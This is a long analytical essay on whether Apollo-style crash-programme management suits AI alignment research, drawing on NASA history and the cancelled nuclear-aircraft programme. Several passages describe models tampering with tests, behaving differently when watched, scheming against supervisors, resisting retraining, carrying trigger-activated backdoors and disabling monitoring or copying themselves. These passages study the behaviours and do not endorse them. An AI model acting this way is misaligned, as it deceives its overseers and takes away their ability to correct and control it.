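# Whether crash-programme management suits AI alignment research

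## What a crash programme is and what alignment research is trying to achieve

A crash programme is an effort that spends heavily and accepts waste to reach a stated goal by an early date. The standard example is Project Apollo, which put American astronauts on the Moon in 1969. People who want another hard problem solved quickly often call for a similar programme. One such problem is AI alignment, which means making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. If a government gave alignment research Apollo's budget and a deadline, would Apollo's management methods be the right way to spend the money?

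Proposals on that scale already exist, though for AI as a whole. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In response, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that Apollo was the better model. Their plan has seven objectives, one of which is safety and security research. They prefer Apollo because it was public and civilian and because it opened technical careers to thousands of students, but they do not discuss how NASA ran the work from day to day. A legislature can copy a budget from one field to another, but whether the management methods can also be copied depends on what the two kinds of work have in common.

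### Apollo as a crash programme

The phrase was in use at the time. Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April 1961, and the next day, according to the encyclopaedia article *Apollo program*, many members of a House committee pledged their support for a crash programme. On 25 May, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". NASA was then less than three years old and, according to *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976), quite unsure of its long-range support. The first landing came on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline, and the sixth and last in December 1972.

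NASA puts the cost of Apollo at $19.4 billion for fiscal years 1960 to 1973, or about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. In its peak year, Apollo took 2.2 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Chessen and Martell treat the 0.4 per cent as an annual rate and so arrive at $100 billion a year in today's terms, but Apollo's average yearly spending was less than half its peak. Other totals differ because they count different things. The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* puts direct costs at $20.6 billion, excluding ground facilities, civil servants' salaries and the tracking network, while the society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the whole lunar effort at $28 billion.

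Most of the money went to outside firms and universities. Contractors had 36,500 people on the work in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966. Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon* gives a similar peak of about 400,000 people. Seamans, who was NASA's general manager for most of the period, writes in *Project Apollo* (2005) that the programme at its height took up 32 per cent of the federal research and development budget.

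A crash programme needs more than size. Kennedy's sentence set a goal and an early deadline. A central authority able to settle arguments and a willingness to waste money to save time mattered just as much.

The foreword to NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), a volume of recollections by Apollo's managers, describes a system that centralised control over everything from design and procurement to testing, spare parts and training. President Kennedy himself settled a dispute over NASA's chosen route to the Moon. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, objected that it was too risky, but Kennedy backed James Webb, NASA's administrator, and NASA kept the route.

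The waste was partly deliberate. According to a writer in Communications of the ACM, when NASA had two workable ways of doing something, it would choose the better-proven and more expensive one. The Manhattan Project went further and built plants for two bomb fuels, because its leaders did not know which they could produce effectively. The project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, against an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. But there were limits to what NASA would spend on Apollo. In 1962 D. Brainerd Holmes, the head of crewed spaceflight, thought the programme was slipping and asked Webb to seek more money from Congress. Webb refused because he wanted Congress to trust NASA's budget requests. He also refused when Holmes then asked him to take the money from NASA's less important projects. Holmes soon left the agency.

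The word "moonshot" has since also been used for a very different way of working. X, the research company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, calls itself a moonshot factory, and its head, Astro Teller, tells teams to begin by trying to prove their project cannot succeed. X gave up on a cargo airship because the first one would have cost $200 million to design and build. The writer in Communications of the ACM objected that this is the opposite of Apollo, where NASA accepted a fixed date and result before it had a prototype to test. Someone who asks for a moonshot in alignment might mean either approach, and each needs a different manager.

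### What alignment research is after

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers with an automatic procedure called training. It exposes the model to enormous amounts of text and other data, and later to practice tasks, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly towards outputs that score better. The resulting model often works very well, but nobody designed its individual parts. An Apollo engineer could point to a valve, say what it was for and produce the drawing that specified it. A researcher who wants to know why a model refused one request and granted a similar one has no such drawing, and has to experiment on the model or try to decipher its numbers.

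This makes good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. Training favours whatever scores well, and different tendencies can earn the same score. For example, a model rewarded whenever a program it writes passes a set of checks may learn to write correct programs, to write programs that pass those checks but fail elsewhere, or to tamper with the checks when it has access to them. The difference may show only in a situation the testers did not think of, perhaps after customers have come to rely on the model. More tests help, but no set of tests covers every situation, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

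Checking also gets harder as models improve. Much of training relies on people to compare answers, review code and mark mistakes, which works as long as they can tell good work from bad. Once a model produces a program too long for anyone to read, or an argument that specialists can barely follow, a reviewer may approve it because it looks right. Training then teaches the model to produce work that looks right, whether or not it is. Some researchers want other AI systems to help with the checking, but people would then have to decide how far to trust those systems.

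Alignment research covers training methods, ways of supervising models, tools for examining their internals and experiments on how they go wrong. Some researchers use "aligned" to mean that a system obeys its user, others that it has good values, and others only that it does not behave dangerously.

### Clear goals and clear methods

*Goals-and-methods matrix* (Turner and Cochrane, 1993), a paper on project management, classifies projects by whether their goals are well defined and whether the methods of achieving them are. This helps in comparing crash programmes with alignment research. The classification gives four kinds of project, each shown here with an everyday example.

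| | Methods well defined | Methods ill defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Goals well defined** | A road bridge of a familiar design | A vaccine against a known virus |
| **Goals ill defined** | Office software for a client who cannot yet say what it should do | A reform meant to make a company more innovative |

The bridge builder can draw up a full schedule before work starts. The vaccine team knows what a successful trial would look like but cannot schedule all the work in advance. The software firm knows how to write programs but will probably spend its early months finding out what the client wants. The company reformers have to work out their goal while they look for ways to achieve it.

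Sorting projects this way is meant to help managers fit their approach to the project. *Perspectives on research in project management* (Turner, Anbari and Bredillet, 2013) places the 1993 matrix in the "contingency school", which holds that every project is different and that managers should adapt their approach accordingly. If that is right, Apollo's success is evidence for its methods only on projects that resemble Apollo in the relevant ways. The matrix sorts projects but does not prove that they need different management, and the clarity it sorts them by is a matter of degree.

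Projects can also move from one box to another. *Moving goals and governance in megaprojects* (Bourne, Bosch-Rekveldt and Pesämaa, 2023) describes a wind farm in northern Sweden whose developer began measuring the wind in 2002. Permits for such a farm take seven or eight years, and the developer had to keep its goals general during that time because the authorities would decide what it could build. It received permission for the three phases, 1,196 turbines in all, in 2012, 2016 and 2018. A detailed plan fixed in 2002 would have committed the developer to turbines and investors that it had good reason to change later.

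Two terms follow from the matrix. Method uncertainty means knowing what would count as success but not how to achieve it. Goal uncertainty means not knowing, or not agreeing on, what would count as success. Funding more attempts is a fairly direct way to address method uncertainty, but it is less obvious how money helps people who disagree about the goal.

The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American government spent $118 billion on energy research in the 35 years after the 1973 oil crisis, and $98 billion on Apollo over 14 years, both in 2008 dollars. Observers generally rate the energy programmes of the 1970s as less successful than Apollo. Those programmes were meant to diversify energy sources, produce commercially viable technology and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. Low funding alone does not explain the difference, because the energy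 programmes received about $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, the same as Apollo's average. But the comparison is imperfect. NASA was its own customer, whereas energy technology had to win over private buyers, which a programme can fail to do even when its goals are clear.

### Where Apollo and alignment belong

Apollo began with a clear goal but no settled way to reach it. When Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing, the United States had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. NASA was considering three routes: sending a single giant rocket directly to the Moon, assembling the spacecraft in Earth orbit, or having a small lander rendezvous in lunar orbit with the ship that would return the crew to Earth. NASA took more than a year to choose the lunar-orbit rendezvous. At a 1989 reunion of Apollo managers, Robert Gilruth, who led the group responsible for crewed flight, recalled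 telling Kennedy that he was not sure a landing was possible. Maxime Faget, the programme's chief spacecraft designer, said at the reunion, "We knew what had to be done," but added that nobody had addressed how to do it in ten years before the announcement.

That uncertainty was fairly tractable, however. NASA's internal studies had already found a landing feasible, and Lambright calls Apollo much more an engineering enterprise than a scientific one, even though it needed large advances in rockets, heat-resistant materials and computers. The engineers were extending known technologies, so they did not have to wait for a fundamental discovery, which nobody can schedule.

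The goal was also not quite as simple as the legend has it. In November 1962 Kennedy asked Webb whether the Moon landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said no, the prime objective was preeminence in space. Seamans, who describes the exchange, adds that Webb still fully supported the landing and used it to defend his budget in Congress. The two men disagreed about the purpose of the landing, but neither doubted what would count as one.

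People disagree about where alignment belongs in the matrix. Those who favour a crash programme tend to put it with Apollo. They think the goal is clear enough to work towards (powerful systems that reliably do what their operators intend and do not deceive or resist them), but that the method is missing. Others put it with the company reform. They regard alignment as an open scientific problem in which researchers are still learning what to measure, so choosing a target early might commit thousands of people to the wrong one. A third, more optimistic view is that steady improvements to present training methods will mostly suffice, which would put alignment closer to the bridge. People hold these different positions partly because they disagree about how hard the problem is and partly because they mean different things by "aligned".

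A crash programme's management does not have to stand or fall as a whole. It combines several practices, each with its own conditions:

- A fixed goal: leaders state one target at the start and hold to it.
- Controlled interfaces: engineers divide the system into parts and agree what may pass across each boundary, so that separate teams can build at the same time.
- Change control: managers keep an approved description of the system and allow no alteration to it without review.
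- A deadline: a date set in advance forces decisions about what to build, what to test and what to drop.
- Advance planning: planners work back from the goal to the date by which each step must be complete.
- Parallel approaches: the programme pays for several rival methods at once until tests show which of them works.
- Added effort: when progress is too slow, leaders add people, money or machines.

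## A goal everyone can check: the Moon landing and "aligned AI"

On 20 April 1961, eight days after Gagarin's flight, Kennedy asked Vice President Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, an uncrewed landing or a crewed one. Officials from NASA and the Defense Department met at the Pentagon on 6 May to work out an answer. NASA's leaders believed that the Soviets could manage the laboratory or the trip around the Moon with the equipment they already had, so they recommended the crewed landing. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, suggested Mars instead. Seamans, who was there, was horrified, because nobody had the technology or knew enough about what such a journey would do to the crew.

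The landing was hard enough that the Soviet lead might not decide the race, yet engineers could start on it at once. Kennedy's sentence specified what they had to deliver, with an act (landing a man on the Moon), a safety condition (returning him safely to Earth) and a date (the end of the decade). A draft of the speech gave the date as 1967, but Webb rang the speechwriter, Ted Sorensen, to object to so bold a public commitment, and they settled on the vaguer wording. NASA's planners kept studying whether they could meet the 1967 date.

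The goal was definite enough for NASA to plan backwards from it. By 16 June a group under William Fleming, an assistant to Seamans, had listed 1,200 tasks and estimated the time, staff and money for each. The group found that buying land and constructing buildings would delay everything else, so NASA had to start on them long before it had decided how to reach the Moon.

The goal also gave managers a way to rank their other work. At the November 1962 meeting where Webb refused to call the landing NASA's top priority, Kennedy replied that programmes essential to the landing were justified and that the rest were secondary. "I'm not that interested in space," he said. Webb responded with a nine-page letter arguing that a landing alone would not make the country preeminent, and Kennedy let the matter drop. Seamans says NASA was "riding two horses", but both sides could say which projects helped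 to put someone on the Moon.

Anyone with a television could see whether NASA had sent a crew to the Moon and brought it back. But Kennedy put no figure on "safely", so a mission with a one-in-three chance of killing its crew would have met his goal if the crew happened to survive. It was much harder to judge how risky the flights were than to see whether a crew had returned.

### How a shared goal settled the choice of route

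The three routes NASA considered differed in how much it would have to launch and where things could go wrong. Direct ascent needed no rendezvous, but it required a giant rocket called Nova, whose first stage would have about six times the thrust of the largest rocket then in development. Earth-orbit rendezvous could use smaller rockets, but more of them. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama, favoured it early on. According to *Contending Modes*, an account of the debate, he sidestepped the problem of launching as many as 15 Saturn rockets in quick succession.

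Lunar-orbit rendezvous saved weight by leaving the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home in lunar orbit while a small lander went down to the surface. A ship that lands on the Moon burns fuel to brake on the way down and to climb back up, and every extra pound it carries requires more fuel for both. William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, calculated in early 1960 that the method could save half or more of the mission's total weight (Hansen 1995, *Enchanted Rendezvous*). The danger was that if the lander missed its rendezvous, the crew could not get home.

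NASA's own experts disagreed about how to reach the Moon. In February 1961, according to the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*, Gilruth's team favoured direct flight and von Braun's favoured Earth-orbit rendezvous. In June a committee under Bruce Lundin compared the rendezvous options. Earth-orbit rendezvous would take five to seven launches of a smaller Saturn, or two or three of a larger one, while lunar-orbit rendezvous might need only one large Saturn. The committee still strongly preferred Earth-orbit rendezvous with two or three large Saturns. It rated lunar-orbit rendezvous lower because the manoeuvre had no backup, tracking stations on Earth could give little help, and the method could not be extended to more demanding missions.

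John Houbolt, a rendezvous specialist at Langley, kept pressing his idea. He wrote twice to Seamans, conceding in the second letter that he might sound like a crank. Seamans was tempted to ask Langley's director to make Houbolt stop, but he had worked on interceptor satellites himself and thought rendezvous quite manageable. He took the idea to Holmes's office, where the chief systems engineer, Joseph Shea, hired an outside company to check the weight estimates. Gilruth's team, which had moved to Houston, came to support the idea. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that Charles Frick, who ran the spacecraft office there, decided that von Braun was the man to persuade.

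Gilruth's side briefed von Braun's for six hours. At a later meeting, in June 1962, von Braun's engineers spent six hours presenting the case for Earth-orbit rendezvous. At the end of the day, von Braun complimented them and endorsed lunar-orbit rendezvous. He said it offered the highest confidence of success within the decade, and that building a separate craft for the landing would simplify the work.

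To change sides, von Braun only had to accept that one route was more likely to meet the goal. He didn't have to concede that his engineers had done poor work or that a rendezvous near the Moon was safe. NASA could also use the goal to decide which objections to ignore. Lundin's complaint about room to grow hardly mattered for landing one crew by 1970. If NASA had been working towards preeminence in space, the complaint would have mattered more, and NASA might have chosen Earth-orbit rendezvous based on the same figures.

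But the goal did not settle everything. Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, never accepted the choice, and argued with NASA's leaders at Huntsville within earshot of reporters. As late as September 1962, a joint study by NASA and the Defense Department recommended developing Nova alongside the smaller rocket in case rendezvous proved slow to master. Kennedy's goal did not specify how much extra danger an earlier landing was worth, so somebody with authority had to decide. On 24 October, Webb wrote to Wiesner that NASA was going ahead.

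### Trying to write the sentence for alignment

The stated aim of Britain's Alignment Project, an international research fund, is the nearest thing alignment has to an official goal. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) quotes it as ensuring that "AI systems operate according to our goals". Such a broad aim may well suit a research fund, but a crash programme's manager could do little with it because it has no date, describes no observable event, and uses "our", which might mean a user, a company, a government or everybody.

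More precise definitions of alignment tend to take one of four forms. A system might be aligned if it follows its operator's intent. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, uses "technical alignment" for making systems robustly pursue the goals their designers intend, and "ethical alignment" for choosing the right goals in the first place. Ethical alignment suggests a second definition, that an aligned system is one with good values. *A+AI* (2024), which proposes a crash project on AI safety, is closer to this when it defines alignment as having goals compatible with humanity's wellbeing.

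Another possible target is a system that accepts correction, meaning that it lets its developers stop or retrain it even when it would choose otherwise. The most modest target is a system that causes no catastrophe. A computer that is locked away would meet that target. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* therefore includes in its definition of a solution the ability to get a significant part of the benefits from at least some superintelligent AI agents (agents far more capable than people).

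An imaginary case shows how much these differ. A drug company uses an AI system to prepare a safety report for the regulator, and a manager tells it to leave out eleven cases of liver damage. The system objects. To keep the customer, the system's developer decides to retrain it to obey such instructions.

| Target | When the manager says to omit the cases | When the developer starts the retraining |
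|---|---|---|
| Follows the operator's intent | Omits them | Accepts it, if the developer counts as the operator |
| Has good values | Refuses, and perhaps warns the regulator | May resist, since the change would make it help to hide harm |
| Accepts correction | The target gives no answer | Accepts it, perhaps under protest |
| Causes no catastrophe | Either would do | Either would do |

Following intent and having good values require opposite things of the report, and having good values and accepting correction may require opposite things of the retraining. A programme could include all four, but someone would have to decide which takes priority when they conflict. A reader's comment on the forum post *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* describes the same problem on a larger scale. The leaders of a fictional AI company want their system to build one kind of utopia, but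 some of their researchers persuade it to follow another policy that is also compatible with humanity's interests. The system is then misaligned from the leaders' point of view, but not from that of people who dislike their utopia.

Even with an agreed ranking, no single event like a splashdown would show that the goal had been met. All four targets describe how a system would behave, including in situations nobody has tested. Reaching one would be like guaranteeing that every future rocket will bring its crew home, which is far more than Kennedy promised. A thousand honest safety reports are good evidence that the next one will be honest if it is similar. They are weaker evidence about a report on which the company's survival depends, and weaker still about reports from a later model.

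### Three research programmes with one name

Researchers are already working towards different targets. In *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) sort the work into three ideals, which differ in what researchers want to align and what they want to align it with. "Task reliability" means that a system's measurable behaviour matches what its developers want. "Social judiciousness" concerns AI as people actually use it, and a system is misaligned in this sense if it creates or worsens harmful trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" concerns whether future systems with superhuman abilities would pursue outcomes people do not want.

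The paper's main claim is that work towards one ideal can set back another. Anyone worried about misinformation will want language models to stop hallucinating, which means stating falsehoods as fact, as they sometimes do. Someone worried about AI takeover might object, because a better-informed model may also be better at scheming against its supervisors unless its developers add specific safeguards. A recommendation system that maximises clicks may do just what its developers want while it polarises its users. Training a model not to write down unpleasant thoughts makes the product more presentable but may teach the model to hide its intentions.

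These arguments rest mostly on plausible cases. The authors cite a 2025 study which found that researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety tend to cite work from their own field, but they accept that this shows only that the two communities are separate, not that their aims conflict. They propose measuring how often reducing hallucinations increases abilities useful for scheming, but leave that to others. They also grant that some work serves several ideals, such as filtering harmful material out of training data or having outsiders test models. The paper therefore gives good reason to doubt that all alignment research contributes to a single result, but it doesn't estimate how often one part of that research undermines another.

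Conflicting requirements are normal in engineering. Apollo's designers could make a part stronger only by making it heavier, but they could judge both effects by how much they changed the chance of getting a crew to the Moon and back by 1970. If a change in training makes a model less likely to spread falsehoods this year but slightly better at deceiving its supervisors in five years, alignment researchers have no agreed way to say whether it is an improvement.

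Evidence may reduce some of this disagreement. Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must mostly think it implausible. Experiments could help resolve that factual dispute, but they won't do the same for disputes about whose interests a system should serve. Lawmakers sometimes leave both kinds of dispute open. According to their paper, the European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and to appropriate technical tools for evaluating models, but does not distinguish between the ideals of alignment. An auditor looking for demographic bias needs very different tests from one looking for an ability to self-replicate.

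### Five assumptions about "solving" alignment

In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), published in the journal Mind & Language, the philosophers Friederich and Dung question whether alignment is something for a great project to solve. They argue that current discussion often treats alignment as binary, a natural kind, mainly a technical and scientific problem, realistically achievable, or clearly operationalizable, and that each of these assumptions may be false. If they are, some would matter much more to a crash programme than others.

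Alignment seems to be a matter of degree rather than something a system either has or lacks. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, prefers to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. A forum essay, *Is alignment even falsifiable*, compares the yes-or-no question to asking whether the absolute value function is differentiable (roughly, smooth). The correct answer is no, because its V-shaped graph has a sharp point at zero, but the function is smooth everywhere else. This does not rule out a programme, but the programme would need a threshold that enough people accept. Regulators, for example, approve or reject medicines even though these too are safe only to a degree.

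A natural kind is a category whose members share some underlying nature, as all samples of gold have the same atomic number. If alignment were a natural kind, researchers should be able to learn a good deal about other systems from a method that worked on one. Dung gives reasons to doubt this. The usual way to make a chatbot helpful and harmless is to train it on people's ratings of its answers, but this also raises its scores on tests of ability, which makes alignment harder to distinguish from ability. Researchers also dispute whether methods for present models will work on superhuman ones. LaCroix distinguishes failures caused by badly specified objectives, by people's inability to see what a system is doing, and by conflicts between the people it affects, and argues that fixing one kind does not guarantee a fix for the others.

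Still, a Moon rocket is not a natural kind, and Apollo's engineers built one by solving many different problems and fitting the solutions together. Alignment might go the same way. Researchers can already make somewhat general findings. Dung cites a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly only when a particular trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. Other developers can learn from this result, whatever alignment turns out to be.

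Whether alignment is mainly a technical problem depends on how broadly it is defined. LaCroix argues that it is fundamentally a governance problem, because engineers cannot decide on everyone's behalf whose interests count. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a related worry that talk of value alignment treats systems in isolation, when they may become tools for exercising power over people. Defenders of the Apollo model could answer that politicians chose the Moon as the goal and engineers worked out how to get there. That division of labour works if the politicians' goal is specific enough to guide the engineers, but "align it with human values" is too vague to do so.

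Nobody was certain that a Moon landing was achievable, but NASA had feasibility studies, and alignment has no equivalent. LaCroix holds that nobody can specify a system's objectives completely and correctly, so institutions will have to manage misalignment over time. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* adds that both the AI and the values it should match keep changing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) rejects the possibility of a solution in its title. But even if perfect alignment is impossible, a useful degree of reliability may still be possible, and a crash programme would aim for that.

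The last assumption is that alignment is clearly operationalizable, meaning that researchers can turn the idea into something they can measure. The comparison with Apollo is weakest here. Superhuman systems do not yet exist, so researchers concerned about AI takeover have to study stand-ins, such as whether present models seem to have undesirable preferences. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers say they are using stand-ins and give each one its own name. In a programme under pressure, people would be tempted to report success on the stand-in as success on the goal. Without a trusted measure, managers could not tell whether the programme was on schedule, nor could they choose between rival methods as NASA chose between routes to the Moon.

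Friederich and Dung also argue that the framing is itself dangerous, because it may push public debate and decisions towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. If people expect a solution to arrive as the atomic bomb did, companies can build more powerful systems on the assumption that the solution will be ready in time, and governments can treat an announcement that someone has solved alignment as permission to go ahead. The danger is greatest when the goal sounds definite but there is no definite test for it. A demanding test could have the opposite effect, since a company that has publicly accepted one has to explain itself if it releases a system that fails.

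### Values inside the experiments

Dung argues that current alignment research mixes value judgements with engineering, so society cannot simply choose the values and leave the rest to researchers. Many findings in the field are what philosophers of science call mixed claims, which report a cause and effect but include a term that contains a value judgement. For example, whether "This training makes the model more harmless" is true depends partly on what one counts as harm.

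The research behind chatbots shows the problem. In 2022 Bai and colleagues trained a model on ratings from paid crowdworkers, who judged for themselves what was helpful and harmless. Dung points out that people may underrate how much a long, careful answer helps them, because it takes effort to read. If so, a model trained on ratings will drift away from real helpfulness, and a finding that such training works will hold only if "helpful" means "rated as helpful".

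He also argues that because evidence never removes all doubt, researchers have to decide how much of it to demand before they call a system aligned. They may approve a dangerous system if they demand too little, or hold back a useful one if they demand too much. Their choice depends on which mistake they think is worse, and in alignment research it can quickly affect what companies release.

One reply is that researchers can state their results conditionally, for example by saying that a method makes models more harmless if "harmless" means whatever these raters approve of. Dung accepts that this might work in principle but complains that researchers seldom do it. None of the abstracts of the empirical studies he discusses labels its assumptions as ethical. The sample is small and hand-picked, and he says only a comprehensive review could establish how common this omission is.

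None of this is an argument against public funding. Dung wants more of it, because the companies that lead alignment research also profit from selling AI and may neglect safety work that is bad for business. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a similar complaint, that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". Dung also suggests citizens' panels, in which a representative group of people hears from experts and then discusses which values the research should assume. A public programme could pay for these too, but it would need to hold them before its engineers settled on the tests, and to accept that the answers might change.

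### Settling for a narrower target

Supporters of a crash programme have a good answer to much of this. Kennedy picked one achievement that would count towards preeminence in space and that everyone could recognise, without waiting for anyone to define preeminence. Alignment researchers could likewise choose a smaller goal that people with quite different views would all be glad to reach, instead of arguing about what "aligned" means.

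One possible goal is a safety case for one model in one use, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that purpose. A programme might promise to convince an independent reviewer by the end of 2028 that a particular model, writing software for a particular company under a stated form of monitoring, cannot switch off the monitoring or copy itself elsewhere. This goal specifies an act, a date and a safety condition. LaCroix's questions about how aligned, for whom and at what cost also have definite answers here. Testers could attack the system and the reviewer could reject the argument, so failure would be visible. People who disagree about good values, or about whether takeover is likely, could still agree that software should not disable its own monitoring.

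Starting small also suits a field in this state. *A+AI* considers the objection that ten thousand researchers would have ten thousand ideas of what AI safety means. It replies that the objection is not fatal but is a reason to begin on a relatively small scale. People would learn from a first safety case how to write and judge the next one.

A more ambitious target is an AI system trustworthy enough to do alignment research. It would need to run experiments competently, report them honestly and not sabotage them, while people and other systems checked its work, but it would not need a complete set of good values. If it succeeded, it could do a great deal of work on the remaining problems. Some evidence suggests that supervisors can be less capable than the systems they train. In a 2023 experiment that Dung describes, Burns and colleagues trained a stronger language model on feedback from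 a weaker one, and under some conditions the stronger model outperformed the weaker one.

Both targets leave a lot out. A safety case covers only the model and use it describes, and companies often change both. It may also depend on the model being too weak to do serious harm, which was the main reason the evaluation group METR gave in October 2026 for agreeing that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. That kind of argument stops holding as models improve. And even if a thousand systems each pass, together they might still concentrate power in a few companies or put many people out of work.

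The AI researcher has a different gap, because people could not check all of its work. They can rerun an experiment, but many alignment questions depend on arguments that experts cannot settle among themselves, and a system that was subtly wrong about those arguments could mislead everyone who relied on it. Deciding how far to trust the system would also be an alignment problem, which the programme would have to solve before it had the system's help.

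A target can also be too narrow because the people setting it cannot imagine anything better. Conitzer's *Ant aligned humans* describes a world in which humans are aligned with ants. The humans help with things ants understand, such as building bridges and defending the colony, but never get to do science. If people hold a far more capable AI system to their present ideas, they might lose as much without noticing. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* also raises the possibility that some AI systems could have moral rights that alignment would violate. A safety case about copying and monitoring does not address either problem.

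For a first programme these omissions may be acceptable. Kennedy's goal left out most of what Webb wanted from space, and NASA still reached the Moon. But the Moon landing was worth having even if nothing followed it, whereas much of the value of a narrow alignment target comes from helping to make later systems safe. The managers of an alignment programme would therefore have to keep the target fixed long enough to reach it, which the American effort to build a nuclear-powered aircraft never did, but also be ready to replace it when a new model made it irrelevant.

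## What happens when the goal keeps changing: the nuclear-powered aircraft

On 28 March 1961, eight weeks before he proposed the Moon landing, President Kennedy asked Congress to end a programme that had spent 15 years and about $1,040 million trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Its engineers had never flown an aircraft on nuclear power or built a prototype. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, later examined the programme's records. Its *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) describes a programme that switched back and forth between research and an accelerated effort to build a weapon.

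The attraction of nuclear power was that a bomber could in theory fly fast to any point on the globe and back, whereas one that burns jet fuel has to trade speed against distance. A jet engine compresses air, heats it and expels it backwards, and a reactor could supply the heat. General Electric worked on a direct cycle, in which the air passes through the reactor. Pratt & Whitney worked on an indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the reactor to the air. In either design, the reactor had to run very hot, and the aircraft had to lift the reactor and the heavy shielding that protected the crew from radiation.

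### Eight objectives in nine years

The Air Force began with a feasibility study in 1946. Two years later a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a strong probability that some version of nuclear flight was possible, but recommended a large programme only if the government decided that the aircraft justified the cost. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of reactors, asked the Defense Department in December 1948 whether it did, and received an answer in March 1951. According to GAO, the AEC had warned by then that it could find enough people to make reasonable progress, but that a "crash program" might badly disrupt its essential production. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the military did need a nuclear aircraft engine, though less urgently than it needed reactors to make fissionable material.

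In 1952 the Air Force sent the AEC its first formal plan. GAO counted eight phases between then and the end.

| Period | Objective | What brought the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 to May 1953 | Fly a nuclear test aircraft in late 1956 | The National Security Council ruled that the country did not need the programme |
| May 1953 to November 1954 | Research on materials and components | The Air Force declared an urgent need for a long-range bomber |
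| November 1954 to December 1956 | Weapon System 125-A, a bomber capable of supersonic flight | Forecasts of its performance fell short |
| January to March 1957 | Engine development, with no plan to fly | A congressional subcommittee asked for a definite objective |
| April 1957 to February 1958 | Engine development, leading to flight in 1963 or 1964 | President Eisenhower rejected proposals for an earlier flight |
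| March to October 1958 | A subsonic military aircraft | The Air Force chose a new mission |
| October 1958 to July 1959 | An aircraft that would stay aloft for long periods and launch missiles | The Pentagon's research director put off plans to fly |
| July 1959 to March 1961 | Better reactors, with flight to follow | Kennedy ended the programme |

The first change was a cut in May 1953, when General Electric had already made most of the main parts of a reactor for ground tests. The Air Force's scientific advisers had said the technology was progressing too slowly to justify the programme and recommended halving it. But by December, the Air Force was telling the AEC that an intercontinental bomber had the highest priority and that a nuclear one might be possible by 1960.

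Weapon System 125-A was the closest the programme came to a crash effort. In March 1955 the Air Force asked for a bomber that would cruise at about nine-tenths of the speed of sound, dash over enemy territory at supersonic speed and enter service in 1963. Contractors started building laboratories in Connecticut and Georgia, and engineers designed a runway for Idaho. The Air Force's advisers warned in June 1955 that the schedule might slip by three to five years because the phases of development overlapped. In October 1956 they added that the hurry to get aircraft into service might be harming research. The government cancelled the bomber that December, after officials met Eisenhower. The programme's chief later explained that the physical limits of the available materials would have made the aircraft heavier, and its supersonic dash shorter, than the Air Force wanted.

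General Electric then had to work without an agreed plan. The company and the Air Force did not put the revised work in writing until July 1957, and about eight months later the objective changed again.

In between, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the congressional subcommittee appealed to Eisenhower for clear objectives and target dates. He replied in March 1958 that everyone on the project clearly understood the goal, an aircraft capable of military missions. Dates, he wrote, "must be somewhat arbitrary" when the work depended on materials and techniques that nobody had yet developed. In February 1959 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the work, found that the programme still had no firm objectives. The committee complained that at least seven advisory groups had reviewed the work in a decade and that the contractors still did not know where they stood.

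They had reason to be confused. In March 1959 Convair won a competition to design the missile-launching aircraft, although nobody had authorised its construction. In June the Joint Chiefs, who had declared a military requirement in 1951, said nuclear aircraft had considerable potential but that they could not at present establish a requirement for one.

*The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight*, a chapter in a history of the Idaho test station, attributes the changes in the programme's goal to two opposing coalitions in Washington. One, made up of the Air Force, the manufacturers and the Joint Committee, wanted to fly early. The other included many scientists, who thought the idea premature, and the Bureau of the Budget and Eisenhower's defense secretary, Charles Wilson, who wanted to hold down military spending. Wilson thought that even if everything had worked, the result would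 have been "a bum airplane". Neither side prevailed for long. Apollo had determined critics too, but Webb could tell them that NASA was going ahead. Nobody below the President had that authority over the nuclear aircraft, and Eisenhower's decisions did not end the argument.

### What the changes cost

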